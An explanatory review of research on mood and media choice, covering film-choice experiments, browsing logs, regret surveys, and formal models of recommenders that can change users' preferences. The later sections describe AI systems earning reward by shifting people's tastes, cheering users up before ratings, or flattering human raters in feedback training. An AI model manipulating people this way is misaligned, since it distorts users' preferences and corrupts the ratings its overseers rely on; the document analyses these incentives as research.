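The moderate game was the popular choice among bored players, but the hard game went with the biggest improvement in mood. A system that used mood as an input would tend to offer them the moderate game, while one that aimed to improve mood might offer the hard one. The second system could be wrong, because bored people who chose the hard game may have been better players, and the same game might only frustrate everyone else.

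### The theory as an equation

Gong and colleagues tried to make the theory precise enough to fail. They assume that the value of a film to a viewer (its subjective value, or SV) is a weighted sum of how activating and how pleasant it is:

SV = Wa × arousal + Wv × valence

Wa and Wv are the weights that the viewer gives to arousal and valence. A positive Wv means that the viewer likes pleasant films, and a negative one means that they prefer unpleasant films. When the viewer chooses between films A and B, the difference in value sets the drift:

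drift = SV(A) − SV(B)

The drift is part of the drift-diffusion model, a standard model of quick decisions. In this model, a point wobbles at random between two boundaries, one for each film, while the drift pulls it towards the better film. The viewer chooses the film whose boundary the point reaches first. A large drift makes choices fast and consistent, and a drift near zero makes them slow and close to random. The distance between the boundaries represents caution, because a wider gap means the viewer gathers more evidence before choosing. The model also includes an initial leaning towards one film, and the time it takes to read the options and press a key. Because these quantities affect choices and response times differently, researchers can estimate all of them from the same data.

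Suppose a comedy has a valence of 2 and an arousal of 1, and a thriller has a valence of −1 and an arousal of 3. For a viewer with Wv = 0.5 and Wa = 0.2, the comedy is worth 1.2 and the thriller 0.1, so the drift is 1.1, towards the comedy. For a viewer with Wv = −0.2 and Wa = 0.4, the comedy is worth 0 and the thriller 1.4, so the drift is −1.4, towards the thriller.

If the viewer starts with no leaning and the random wobble has its usual size of 1, the probability of choosing A is 1 / (1 + exp(−drift × boundary distance)). With a boundary distance of 2, the first viewer picks the comedy about 90% of the time and the second about 6%. An app that applied the first viewer's weights to the second would rank the wrong film first almost every time, even if it measured the second viewer's mood and both films perfectly.

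An app can also easily learn the wrong weights from correct observations. A viewer with Wv = 0.1 and Wa = −0.4 has a drift of 1.1 towards the comedy too, but mainly because the comedy is calm. If the alternative were an equally calm but gloomy drama (valence −1, arousal 1), the viewer who likes pleasant films would choose the comedy about 95% of the time, and the viewer who likes calm films would choose it about 65% of the time. An app that had only offered comedies against thrillers couldn't tell these viewers apart. Gong and colleagues avoided this problem by using pairs that differed in valence alone, arousal alone, both or neither.

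Mood enters by changing the weights. Gong and Huskey (2023), in *Consider the time dimension*, write out a longer equation in which a film's value also depends on the viewer's mood and on how that mood combines with the film's qualities. The viewer is in the same mood whichever film they are considering, so the terms for mood alone cancel when they compare two films. What remains for valence is:

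Wv = b1 + b5 × mood valence

Here b1 is the viewer's basic liking for pleasant films, and b5 is how much that liking changes as their mood improves. Mood management theory implies that b5 is negative, since people should want pleasant films more when they feel worse.

### What people chose

Gong and colleagues used a computer to shorten the plots of 42,306 films to single sentences and labelled them by the emotional ratings of their words. After checking the labels with 164 people, they kept 56 summaries. In each of seven rounds, participants read and rated eight summaries, then made 20 choices between pairs as quickly as possible.

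In 2020, 140 students at the University of California, Davis, chose between films in whatever mood they happened to be in. When two films differed only in valence, the drift towards the pleasant one was −0.162, so the students tended to choose the unpleasant film. This preference was consistent but modest. With a boundary distance of 2, it means choosing the unpleasant film about 58% of the time. For well-matched films the drift was −0.004, which gives almost exactly the even split that the model predicts. The students' moods had no detectable influence on their choices, and the students showed no clear preference for exciting films.

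In 2021 Gong and colleagues repeated the experiment with 127 students, using pictures to put them in one of four moods before each set of choices. The drift towards pleasant films was −0.124 in a bad mood and −0.058 in a good one, so students leaned towards unpleasant films in both moods, but more so in a bad one. This made b5 positive, the reverse of what the theory implies. On the same assumptions as before, though, the share of unpleasant choices rose only from about 53% in a good mood to 56% in a bad one. This time the students also preferred exciting films, whether the pictures had calmed or excited them.

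The 2022 experiment used the same method with 301 adults who roughly matched the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. The planned analysis found no reliable preference for unpleasant films (−0.023 in a bad mood and −0.008 in a good one), no reliable effect of mood on that preference, and no general preference for exciting films. The preferences reappeared only when Gong and colleagues added age to the analysis, which they hadn't planned to do. The drift towards pleasant films was then about −0.400 + 0.008 × age, or −0.24 at age 20, zero at 50 and +0.16 at 70. The preference for exciting films also reversed at about 50.

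Gong and colleagues nevertheless write that all three experiments showed a preference for negative, high-arousal content, and that they have "fully falsified" the prediction about valence. The UC Davis press release *To Combat Life's Stress, People Seek Negative Entertainment* goes further and reports the preference for negative content in all adults under 50, a claim based on a line fitted to the data in an unplanned analysis. The release also reports that a bad mood seems to strengthen the preference, but this happened only in the 2021 experiment. The evidence is stronger that people in a bad mood don't turn to pleasant films, since none of the three experiments found that they did. The preference for unpleasant films was reliable only among students.

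In all three samples, people were less cautious when two films differed in valence than when they were alike. UC Davis applies this to Netflix's rows of similar titles, which may make viewers hesitate. In the model, less caution means that the boundaries are closer together, which also makes choices less consistent. With a drift of 1.1, halving the distance between the boundaries from 2 to 1 lowers the probability of choosing the comedy from 90% to 75%. An app could therefore change what people pick by rearranging the menu, without changing their weights.

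### How a defender of the theory might reply

A defender of the theory could object that the students only read film summaries. The theory says people choose media for relief, and choosing a film they never watched brought them none. A one-sentence plot about a murder may also sound more like a story than one about a happy family. If so, the students were choosing conflict over dullness, and might still have put on a comedy after a bad day. Gong and colleagues accept that quick choices between two hypothetical films don't closely resemble real viewing. They also did not test two of the theory's four predictions, those about absorbing content and reminders of a bad mood.

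A weaker objection is that participants chose too quickly. Zillmann describes mood management as largely automatic, so it should work in quick choices. The objection that the participants were students has some force against the 2020 and 2021 results. But the broader 2022 sample didn't support the theory either, since people in a bad mood still showed no extra liking for pleasant films.

In *How current mood state influences song selection behaviors*, a thesis with two experiments, participants rated positive songs as more desirable than negative ones whether they were happy, neutral, sad or angry. The thesis presents this as support for mood management theory, but participants may simply like positive songs. The theory's distinctive prediction is that the preference grows as mood worsens, and a preference that holds "regardless of current mood" is poor evidence for that.

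Researchers have recently moved towards narrower claims and more natural settings. Ulusoy's *Media Selection Processes in Entertainment* reviews mood optimisation alongside theories about self-regulation and the need for information. *Revisiting the Digital Jukebox in Daily Life* followed up the music experiments by studying 144 people's everyday Spotify listening over two weeks, and its results largely did not support the theory.

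### From one choice to a lasting taste

The equation for Wv describes the nurse's two bad months more exactly. If only her mood changes, her weight on pleasant films changes with it and returns to normal when she recovers. If her preferences shift, b1 or b5 changes, and she chooses differently even in a mood she has been in before. To detect that shift, researchers would have to estimate the same person's weights at least twice, some time apart, in comparable moods. Gong and colleagues estimated them in a single session of about an hour. The difference they found between younger and older adults isn't evidence that anyone's tastes changed, since the two groups grew up with different films.

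Even within an evening, one choice affects the next. Gong and Huskey describe a viewer who watches a crime film, becomes sad and then picks a comedy to recover. Most experiments treat each choice as separate, so they would miss this connection. If an app had chosen the crime film, it would also have influenced the viewer's choice of the comedy.

Zillmann's account of learning raises the possibility of a longer-lasting effect. To test this, researchers would have to give some people calm programmes whenever they felt stressed, give others something else, and later let both groups choose freely. *Entertainment contributes to adaptive coping* notes that researchers have traditionally studied the short-term effects of entertainment, and this is true of the experiments on mood and choice.

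These experiments are even less suited to showing what people prefer on reflection, because the experimenters often deliberately made participants bored, stressed or angry before offering them a choice. The men who read bad news while waiting to get back at the supervisor may have been doing what they wanted at the time, but Knobloch-Westerwick and Alter didn't ask them the next day whether they were glad they had stayed angry.

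## Logs, diaries and surveys of everyday media use

Researchers who study everyday media use can see what people do on ordinary days, but they cannot control people's moods or options as they could in a laboratory. Some collect logs, the records that browsers, phones and streaming services keep of what people open and when. Others use experience sampling, in which an app prompts people at intervals to report how they feel and what they are doing. A few also ask people whether they regret what they watched.

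### Worse moods and grimmer web pages

*Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health* (Kelly and Sharot, 2024) combined browser logs with mood ratings in four studies of 1,145 people. In the first study, 287 people browsed the web for 20 minutes a day over five days and then submitted their browsing history. In the second, 447 people did the same for 30 minutes on one day. Most of them also rated their mood just before and after browsing.

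Kelly and Sharot scored each page using a dictionary that rates words from 0 (most negative) to 1 (most positive). A page's negative score is the share of its words rated 0.25 or lower, such as "despise" and "danger". Its positive score is the share rated 0.75 or higher, such as "delicious" and "admire". On average, about 3% of the words people read were negative and 15% were positive. The negative scores matched human ratings of the same pages fairly well, but the positive scores matched them less well. The method ignores context, so "danger" counts as negative even in "out of danger".

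People who felt worse before browsing read more negative pages, with standardised coefficients of −0.08 in the first study and −0.10 in the second. Both results only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048 and 0.049). People who read more negative pages also felt worse afterwards, after allowing for their mood beforehand (−0.04 and −0.09). Those with more symptoms of poor mental health read more negative pages, with correlations of 0.13 and 0.14. Positive words had no consistent link with mood or symptoms.

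These links are very small. At a correlation of 0.1, mood accounts for about 1% of the variation in how negative people's reading is. Someone whose mood is one standard deviation below average would read about 32 negative words per thousand, compared with 31 for the average person. An app that guessed which of two people was in the worse mood by checking whose pages were more negative would be right about 53% of the time.

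To find out whether browsing affects mood or mood affects browsing, Kelly and Sharot had 102 people each read two pages from a set of either six very negative pages or six neutral ones. The negative pages, chosen from the most negative in the earlier studies, lowered mood considerably (a coefficient of −0.50). Everyone then browsed freely for ten minutes. The group that had read negative pages chose pages with 3.4% negative words, compared with 2.6% for the other group, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations.

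Kelly and Sharot conclude that negative pages worsen mood and that worse mood leads people to negative pages. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second, because the pages affected other things besides mood. Someone who has just read about a murder trial may look up the verdict out of curiosity, whatever their mood. To isolate the effect of mood, researchers would have to lower it another way, such as with sad music. Kelly and Sharot also didn't randomly assign people to the two groups. They recruited both groups with identical advertisements within 35 minutes of each other, so the groups were probably similar.

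They describe the result as a self-reinforcing loop, but it is weak by their own figures. In the second study, a fall in mood of one standard deviation went with pages that were 0.097 standard deviations more negative. Pages that much more negative would lower mood by another 0.097 × 0.093, or about 0.009 standard deviations, so the loop would die out almost immediately. It could still matter if noisy measurements hid a stronger link, if small effects built up over months, or if a recommender amplified it.

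### Labels that predict how a page will feel

Kelly and Sharot next tested whether people would choose differently if they knew how a page was likely to make them feel. They showed 109 people three common Google searches, each with one positive, one neutral and one negative result. About half of the participants also saw a scale beside each result, from "feel better" to "feel worse". They chose fewer negative pages than the rest (p = 0.043), although the labels accounted for only about 4% of the variation in those choices. The increase in positive choices was not quite significant (p = 0.052). As before, the researchers did not randomise the groups.

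In a follow-up, all 200 participants saw the labels. They chose positive pages 48% of the time and negative ones 24% of the time, and felt better after the more positive pages. But the follow-up had no group without labels, so it can't show how much the labels improved anyone's mood. A "feel better" label might also lead people to expect a better mood and then report one.

MIT News' *Study*, a press release about the research, goes beyond these results. It reports that labels made people more likely to choose positive content, and quotes Sharot as saying that people's symptoms worsen after negative browsing. The experiments measured changes in mood over minutes and did not track symptoms.

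Labels nevertheless offer an alternative to the mood-aware systems described so far, because the user decides what to do with the information. Kelly and Sharot advise against labelling pages by emotion alone. They give the example of a person looking up smoking and cancer, who may want the most upsetting page because it could save their life. Their browser plug-in, Digital Diet, also scores search results for how much they help people understand a topic and how useful they are in practice.

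### Whether people repair bad moods in daily life

Kelly and Sharot's web users did the reverse of what mood management theory predicts. The best-known evidence that people do repair bad moods in daily life comes from *Hedonism and the choice of everyday activities* (Taquet, Quoidbach and colleagues, 2016). The study used a free French phone app to ask over 28,000 people at random times how happy they were, from 0 to 100, and which of 25 activities they were doing.

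People who felt bad were more likely to be doing something pleasant a few hours later, such as sport, and people who felt good were more likely to be doing something useful but unpleasant. In an example from Taquet and colleagues, someone with a mood score of 10 on a Sunday morning has a 4.3% chance of walking in nature that afternoon, compared with 2.1% for someone with a score of 90. The person with the higher score is more likely to clean the flat (5.6% against 4.4%). The researchers call this pattern hedonic flexibility, meaning that people seek comfort when they are low and do chores when they feel good enough to face them.

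Some of these activities are hardly choices. For example, happy people were also more likely to be queueing later, but a good mood is rarely the reason people queue.

A more serious problem is that when Taquet and colleagues estimated how earlier mood affects a later activity, they held constant the mood people reported during that activity. Suppose people toss a coin to decide whether to play sport, and sport adds 10 points to their mood, which otherwise stays the same. Among people who later report a mood of 70, those playing sport must have started at 60 and the others at 70. Feeling worse would then appear to lead people to play sport, even though the choice was random. Likewise, if housework lowers mood, people doing it will seem to have started out happier. The method can therefore produce the reported pattern even if mood has no influence on choice.

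Two smaller studies found no such influence. *Characterizing Adolescent Social Media Experiences and Links to Momentary Affect* collected 2,119 reports from 91 adolescents and found that earlier mood didn't predict later social media use. But the estimate for negative mood was imprecise, compatible with anything from a 16% fall in the odds of use to a 52% rise. Pichardo and Mausbach (2023), in *RELATIONS BETWEEN MOOD AND DAILY ACTIVITIES*, followed 50 informal caregivers. Their mood on one day didn't predict how many activities they did the next day, or how much they enjoyed them.

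Whether people repair a low mood may also depend on their history of depression. Taquet, Quoidbach and colleagues (2020), in *Mood Homeostasis, Low Mood, and History of Depression*, measured how strongly people's activities steadied their moods. A score near 1 means that people reliably turn to uplifting activities when they feel low, and a score near 0 means that they don't. People without a history of depression scored 0.68, and people with one scored 0.03. If this difference is real, an app that assumes everyone repairs a bad mood would be most wrong about people with a history of depression, for whom the mistake matters most.

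Studies of music help explain why mood alone predicts so little. *Music listening patterns and their associations with mood regulation* (Wang, Cai and Wang, 2026) covers 5,448 listening episodes reported by 128 students over two weeks. The students reported the largest improvements in mood when they had put music on to manage their mood. But they reported both their purpose and the improvement themselves, so those who expected music to help may have been more likely to say it had. The paper also cites an earlier experience-sampling study in which listeners achieved their emotional goals in fewer than half of episodes.

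### Guilt after unwinding

A programme can suit someone's mood and still leave them unhappy about having watched it. In *The guilty couch potato*, Reinecke, Hartmann and Eden surveyed 471 people about playing video games or watching television after work or study, to examine ego depletion, the disputed idea that people use up their self-control over the day. Participants who felt more depleted were more likely to see their viewing or gaming as procrastination and to feel guilty about it. Participants who felt guiltier reported less recovery and, according to Consultant360's *Guilt may spoil restorative effects of entertainment*, less vitality.

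So the people most in need of a rest may get the least from it. But the survey can't show that guilt was the reason. Someone who is still exhausted after two hours of television might feel guilty because it didn't help. *The guilty couch potato* is sometimes cited too confidently. A later study, *Intellectual television harms relaxation games help us detach*, cites work by Reinecke and colleagues for the claim that guilt "negates any recovery effects", which a correlation can't establish.

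The same researchers, Johnson, Eden and colleagues, later surveyed about 395 people in two waves. They report in *Self-Control and Need Satisfaction in Primetime* that television and social media can help restore self-control when they make people feel autonomous and competent.

The nurse's guilt about watching a baking programme while the laundry waits could mean at least two things. She may believe on reflection that she should have done the laundry, or she may have grown up with a rule that television is for lazy people, which she would reject if she thought about it. An app that treated her guilt as a complaint would be right in the first case but would deprive her of a deserved rest in the second.

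Measuring relaxation instead wouldn't solve this. Kuykendall, Lei and colleagues (2024) used a daily diary and two studies in which people reconstructed the previous day to compare television with other leisure activities. People felt similarly relaxed and detached from stress during both. The researchers had predicted that television would do less to provide meaning, a sense of mastery and closeness to others. A system that targets relaxation would have no basis for recommending an evening with friends over an evening of television, even to someone who would value the time with friends more.

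### Which sessions people regret

For *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024), Guo, Fu and colleagues took screenshots of 17 Android users' phones every five seconds for a week. Participants said why they were opening an app, then reviewed their screenshots at the end of each day and rated how much they regretted each session. OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted 34,313 social media screenshots by activity, and its labels matched those of human judges on about 79% of a test sample.

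Participants in a study by Guo and colleagues regretted sessions most when they had opened an app with no goal, and least when they wanted to get something done. Within social media apps, they most regretted recommended posts and comment threads, and seldom regretted messages to people they knew. Recommended posts still predicted regret after the researchers controlled for the app, session length and the user's intention. But they didn't control for mood, and a person feeling low might both scroll further and judge the day more harshly.

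People often did something other than what they had planned. In sessions that participants began in order to communicate, only 37% of screenshots showed them communicating. On Instagram, they tended to start with messages and accounts they followed, then move towards recommended posts after about a minute. They regretted departing from their plan only slightly more than keeping to it.

Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Scroll Again*, asked 21 people, mostly students, to rate their regret immediately after 1,445 social media sessions. The median session lasted 1.4 minutes. The strongest predictor of regret was people's sense that they had stayed longer than they intended, with a coefficient of 0.76, compared with 0.36 for session length. When the researchers included both in one model, the coefficient for length fell to 0.18, while the other hardly changed.

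Ahmed and colleagues asked about intentions after the session, in the same short survey as regret, so a person who already regretted a session might remember having planned a shorter one. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by asking beforehand, and found that session length still predicted regret after accounting for intentions. But they asked about the purpose of the session, not its planned length.

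Participants also regretted night-time sessions more, even after Ahmed and colleagues adjusted for session length. The researchers suggest this is because the alternative at night, sleep, is more valuable. They report a similar effect when people came to social media from a work app, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

Participants in one study wore a smartwatch that recorded heart rate, skin temperature and movement, which makes the study a useful test for mood-aware systems. A model using only phone data from before a session could tell a more regretted session from a less regretted one by the same person about 73% of the time. Adding the watch data raised this to 74%.

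### Regret as a sign of reflective preference

Regret is useful evidence because a person who regrets watching a film thinks another choice would have been better, whereas a person who feels sad after a film may still be glad to have seen it. If the nurse keeps choosing clips at midnight and regretting them, her choices in the moment probably conflict with what she prefers on reflection, though her viewing log would show only that she likes clips.

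But a regret rating also depends on the alternative a viewer has in mind. She may regret the clips because she should have been asleep, in which case better clips wouldn't help but an earlier reminder might. She may also be no calmer or better informed when she rates the clips than when she chose them. Reinecke and colleagues' tired participants judged themselves more harshly, so a low mood could raise regret without any change in what a person values.

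The timing of a survey also affects which regrets it records. Guo and colleagues cite research by the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec, who found that in the short term people mostly regret things they did, and in the long term things they failed to do. A survey at the end of the day can record that the nurse regrets watching an hour of clips, but it will probably miss any regret she feels ten years later about the novels she never read.

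Low regret is even harder to interpret. The nurse may stop regretting the clips because the app now ends her sessions on time, or because she has given up on going to bed early. In the second case, her regret ratings would fall even though the app may have changed her standards as well as her habits. A company that trained its recommender to minimise regret could therefore reward it for causing the shift in preferences that the company was trying to avoid.

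### Copying the choices of someone who feels low

Kelly and Sharot suggest that recommenders trained on past behaviour might prolong a person's mood by promoting more of the same content. They didn't study a recommender, but one could turn a slight tendency into a strong one. Suppose that, when the nurse is low, she opens 11 out of every 20 grim stories she is offered and 10 out of every 20 light ones. A system that ranks stories purely by the chance of a click would put every grim story above every light one, so grim stories would fill the top of her screen.

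Designers can reduce this effect by mixing in other material. A system would also need a lot of data to detect such a small difference in one person. The danger is greater for people with a stronger tendency. Wang and colleagues describe research in which distressed listeners tended to choose negative music that did little for their well-being. A system that copied those choices would keep giving them music that does little to help.

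Replacing all sad content with cheerful content would be a mistake, because past choices alone don't show whether a person wants comfort or information, or is stuck in a habit they would like to break.

### What logs cannot separate

Even very large logs don't show why people choose the music they play. Heggli, Stupacher and Vuust (2021), in *Diurnal fluctuations in musical preference*, analysed more than two billion plays on Spotify and found that listening falls into five blocks, from morning to late night. In general, people play calmer music late at night and livelier music during the day and in summer. Night-time listeners may feel calm, want to become calm, or want to avoid waking a child. The researchers also found that playlists reflect the time of day more than individual tracks do, so someone who plays a late-night playlist is partly following its maker's idea of what suits the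 hour.

A log of short-video viewing is equally ambiguous. *A motivation-based theoretical framework for understanding short-form video use and mental health* points out that a ten-minute break that refreshes a student and a ten-minute escape from an essay can look identical in the data. The difference may matter for health. *Association Between Short-Form Video Use and Mental Health*, a meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.34 between depression and problematic use, compared with 0.09 for routine use. These correlations don't show whether the depression or the video use came first, and the definition of problematic use may include distress.

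A nurse may watch a soothing clip at eleven at night for reasons other than her mood or taste. She may have too little time for a film, or the app may have put the clip at the top of the screen because she watched a soothing clip yesterday, which was itself at the top because of what she had watched before. Researchers can ask about her mood and record what else the app offered her. If eight of the ten videos on her screen are soothing and she picks one at random, she has an 80% chance of choosing a soothing one even if she doesn't prefer them.

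Even a complete record of the nurse's screen may not show whether the app changed her preferences. An app that works well offers soothing clips on the nights when it predicts she will want them, so its offers depend on the same mood and tastes that affect her choices. To separate the app's effect from that of her mood and tastes, someone has to vary what it shows for reasons unrelated to her, as platforms do when they randomise their rankings.

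## Formal models of systems that can change the preferences they serve

Researchers can use a mathematical model to work out when an app would earn more reward by changing someone's preferences, even though they can't tell from a viewing log whether it has done so. Developers usually train AI systems as though people's preferences were fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* and ask what a system should aim for when its actions can change how people judge it.

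### A way of scoring that can change

Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of reinforcement learning. In the standard version, a system in situation s takes an action a and arrives in a new situation s′, and a fixed reward function R(s, a, s′) scores that step. Carroll and colleagues add a variable, θ (theta), for the person's state of mind, which includes anything that affects how they evaluate the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R(θ; s, a, s′), so the same clip might score 5 with a person in one state of mind and 9 with the same person in another. The model also specifies how likely each action is to lead to each new situation and each new θ, so an action can change both what the person gets and how they score it.

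If one policy, or rule for choosing actions, is best by every reward function the person could come to have, the system should follow it. Often there is no such policy, and Carroll and colleagues call these cases normatively ambiguous. In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob. He scores the first at −100 but, once it has converted him, scores each later one at +100. Before his conversion, Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he were to become a believer, but afterwards he wants it always to show them. Someone has to decide whether to use Bob's earlier or later scores before calling either policy best.

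Two simple answers give two objectives:

real-time total = sum over steps t of R(θₜ; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

initial-preference total = sum over steps t of R(θ₀; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

The first scores each step by the person's state of mind at that step, θₜ, while the second scores every step by their state of mind at the start, θ₀, however much they have changed since.

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning resemble the real-time objective, because they are rewarded for engagement from users as they are at that moment. The initial-preference objective resembles one common way of training assistants. Developers fit a reward model, a program that predicts how a person would rate a reply, and then train the assistant to score well on it. If the reward model stays fixed, so do the preferences it represents. Both comparisons are simplifications, since real developers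 mix objectives and retrain their models.

### Ten evenings of programmes or clips

Suppose a user at first scores a thoughtful programme at 6 and a soothing clip at 5. After watching one clip, she scores clips at 9 and programmes at 2, and her scores do not change again.

If the app shows a programme on each of T evenings, the real-time total is 6T. If it shows clips, the first scores 5 and the rest score 9 each, so the total is 5 + 9(T − 1), or 9T − 4. Over one evening the programme scores higher, 6 to 5. Over two evenings the clips score higher, 14 to 12, and the gap grows with each further evening.

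| Plan for ten evenings | Real-time total | Total by initial preferences | Total by shifted preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmes | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| Clips | 86 | 50 | 90 |

An app with the real-time objective and a ten-evening horizon would show the clips, and one with the initial-preference objective would show the programmes. The user's own preferences wouldn't settle which plan is better, because the shift reverses them. Before it, she would prefer ten programmes to ten clips by 60 to 50, and after it she would prefer the clips by 90 to 20.

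The real-time total of 86 adds scores from two different scales. Suppose the shifted user has the same tastes but uses lower numbers, so that clips score 4.5 and programmes 1. She still strongly prefers clips, but their total over ten evenings is now 5 + 9 × 4.5 = 45.5, which is lower than the total for programmes. Her choices between clips and programmes don't show which set of numbers is right.

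The same numbers can describe a change that most people would call an education. Suppose the programme is the user's usual thriller and the clip is her first opera. She expects to enjoy the opera slightly less, but it changes her, and from then on opera scores 9 and thrillers 2. Siding with the initial preferences is tempting in the original example because the clips sound like a decline. Carroll and colleagues make the same point by telling a different story about the mathematics of Bob's case. They conclude that the structure of a problem may not be enough to identify the right objective.

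The scores of 9 and 2 don't record how the change came about. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people whose moral preferences vary over time, and distinguishes legitimate changes, which an AI system should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. Later answers probably deserve more weight if they reflect more careful thought, and less if the user prefers clips because a month of late nights has left her unable to concentrate.

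### When a shift is worth the system's while

Carroll and colleagues define a system as influencing a person if the person's way of scoring develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. The system has an incentive to influence the person if every policy that is best by its objective does so.

A longer horizon lets a system learn slower kinds of influence, such as teaching a difficult subject or gradually wearing down a taste. It also gives the system more time to make up an initial loss. The first clip scores one point less than a programme, and each later clip scores three points more. If later clips scored only 6.1, the gain would be a tenth of a point an evening, and the shift wouldn't raise the total score until T = 12. So a long enough horizon can give a system an incentive to cause a change that brings very little benefit per day.

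Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases with two reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, the real-time objective favours the change once the horizon is long enough.

Many systems have no fixed horizon and instead discount future rewards. With the scores of 6, 5, 9 and 2, the shift gives a higher discounted total if each evening counts for more than a quarter as much as the evening before. Jain and colleagues' recovery program uses a 5% daily discount, so each day counts for 95% as much as the day before. That is well above the threshold, but the tastes of its simulated users cannot change.

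Shortening the horizon removes some of these incentives but creates others. Clickbait raises tonight's clicks but lowers users' trust in the platform later, so a system that counts only tonight will choose it, while one that counts the next few months may not. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Even a system that counts only one evening would still cause the shift if the first clip scored 7 instead of 5, because the clip would then score higher than the programme that night.

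### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ in which set of the user's preferences they use to score outcomes. The table applies them to the ten evenings, assuming that the user's preferences would stay the same without the app and that an evening without it would score 4 by either set of preferences.

| Objective | Scores that count | Best plan here | Main weakness |
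|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The user's on each evening | Clips | Rewards shifts that raise later scores |
| Final | The user's at the end | Clips | Rewards any change that improves the final verdict |
| Initial | The user's at the start | Programmes | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the app | Programmes | Gives up on helping her improve on them |
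| Constrained real-time | The user's on each evening, with no influence allowed | Programmes | May leave little to do |
| Myopic | Tonight's only | Programmes | Misses later harm |
| Privileged | Those the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Requires a value judgement |
| ParetoUD | All of them | Several, including clips every evening | Often allows only inaction |

The half of these objectives that choose the programmes would also keep the opera lover on thrillers for life. The initial-preference objective can do worse. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy ways of thinking when developers fit a therapy chatbot's reward model to him. The chatbot then encourages those thoughts, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends this worry to whole societies. Assistants that personalise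 their replies to a user's current preferences could keep people's values fixed when they would otherwise have changed.

The initial-preference objective also does not guarantee that a system will leave people as they are. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life once he had it. Under this objective, an assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes.

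The final objective gives systems the most freedom to influence people, because it ignores their initial preferences. In the example, it favours a clip even for a single evening, since the user who has just watched it scores it at 9, against 6 for the programme. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train assistants, in which people choose between finished replies and the assistant learns to produce the kind they prefer. An assistant could improve its results by writing better replies or by winning over the person who judges them, for example with flattery.

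ParetoUD, their own proposal, accepts a plan only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing by every set of preferences the user could reach. It then looks for an acceptable plan that no other beats by every set of preferences. The rule gives odd results here. Doing nothing scores 40 over ten evenings. Ten clips pass because they score 50 by the initial preferences and 90 by the shifted ones. Ten programmes fail because they score 60 by the initial preferences but only 20 by the shifted ones. The rule therefore rejects the plan that the user wants now because of preferences she would never have unless the app created them.

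Small changes in the numbers can also rule out everything the app could show. If an evening without the app scores 5.8 by both sets of preferences, every mixture of programmes and clips fails the rule. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that doing nothing always passes, so the rule would probably recommend it in many real settings.

These examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often real systems fail in these ways. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system knows all the reward functions and how each action changes them, which no developer does. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help friends and relatives who are changing, and do so in acceptable ways, without a theory of whose preferences should count.

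### Cheering people up before asking for a rating

Because θ includes emotions, the model treats a passing good mood like a lasting change in taste. Carroll and colleagues think that temporary states, such as fullness after a meal, generally shouldn't count as changes in the reward function. But current methods for learning preferences from ratings don't separate such states from lasting preferences, so a person's mood affects what the system learns about their preferences.

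If viewers give higher ratings when they are in a good mood, a system can raise its ratings by cheering them up, without choosing programmes that suit their taste better. Suppose a good programme earns a rating of 6 and a weak one earns 4, and a compliment or a funny clip just before the rating screen adds 3 to either. The weak programme with a compliment scores 7, more than the good programme without one. If the system can't do both equally well, training will favour the compliment, because it adds three points and choosing the better programme adds only two.

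The effect of mood alone cancels in Gong and Huskey's equation for choices between films, but it doesn't cancel here, because the system's action changes the mood in which the viewer gives the rating. A weak programme would then look good in the data whenever a compliment happened to follow it.

A short horizon is also enough to create an incentive to change moods. A shift in taste with small benefits has to last several evenings to be worthwhile for the system, but a good mood can raise every rating in the same session. A developer who shortens the horizon to keep the system from changing tastes could therefore leave its incentive to change moods intact.

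A better mood may be valuable in itself, and a user who asked the app to cheer her up got what she asked for. The problem arises when the developer treats her rating as a judgement of the programme. She may have given a high score because she enjoyed the programme, because she liked the compliment, or because she was happy and would have rated anything highly. Asking her the next day would remove some of this effect, though her memory of the evening may still depend on how it ended.

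### Long sessions that people don't want

A platform can also fail its users without changing their preferences. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) assume a platform that aims to make people happy but can only observe how long they stay. They compare it to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, although the guest was hoping the bowl would go away.

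In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item, the impulsive self carries on automatically with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. It remains interested after each item with probability q, and while it is interested, an item is worth v on average. Time spent on an item could instead have gone on something else worth W. If the user visits at all, the average session has these results:

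items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the part of the session that the reflective self wants. The second covers the rest of the session, when the user gains nothing and loses W with every item.

| Content (v = 3, W = 1) | p | q | Items watched | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Fairly moreish | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
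| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.83 | 6 | 12 |

Very moreish content and content that stays interesting both produce sessions of six items, but the first is worth nothing to the user and the second is worth 12. The platform can't tell which it has from session length alone. If it keeps making content more moreish, engagement rises steadily until the moreishness, p, passes 0.8. Visits then have a negative value, and the user suddenly quits.

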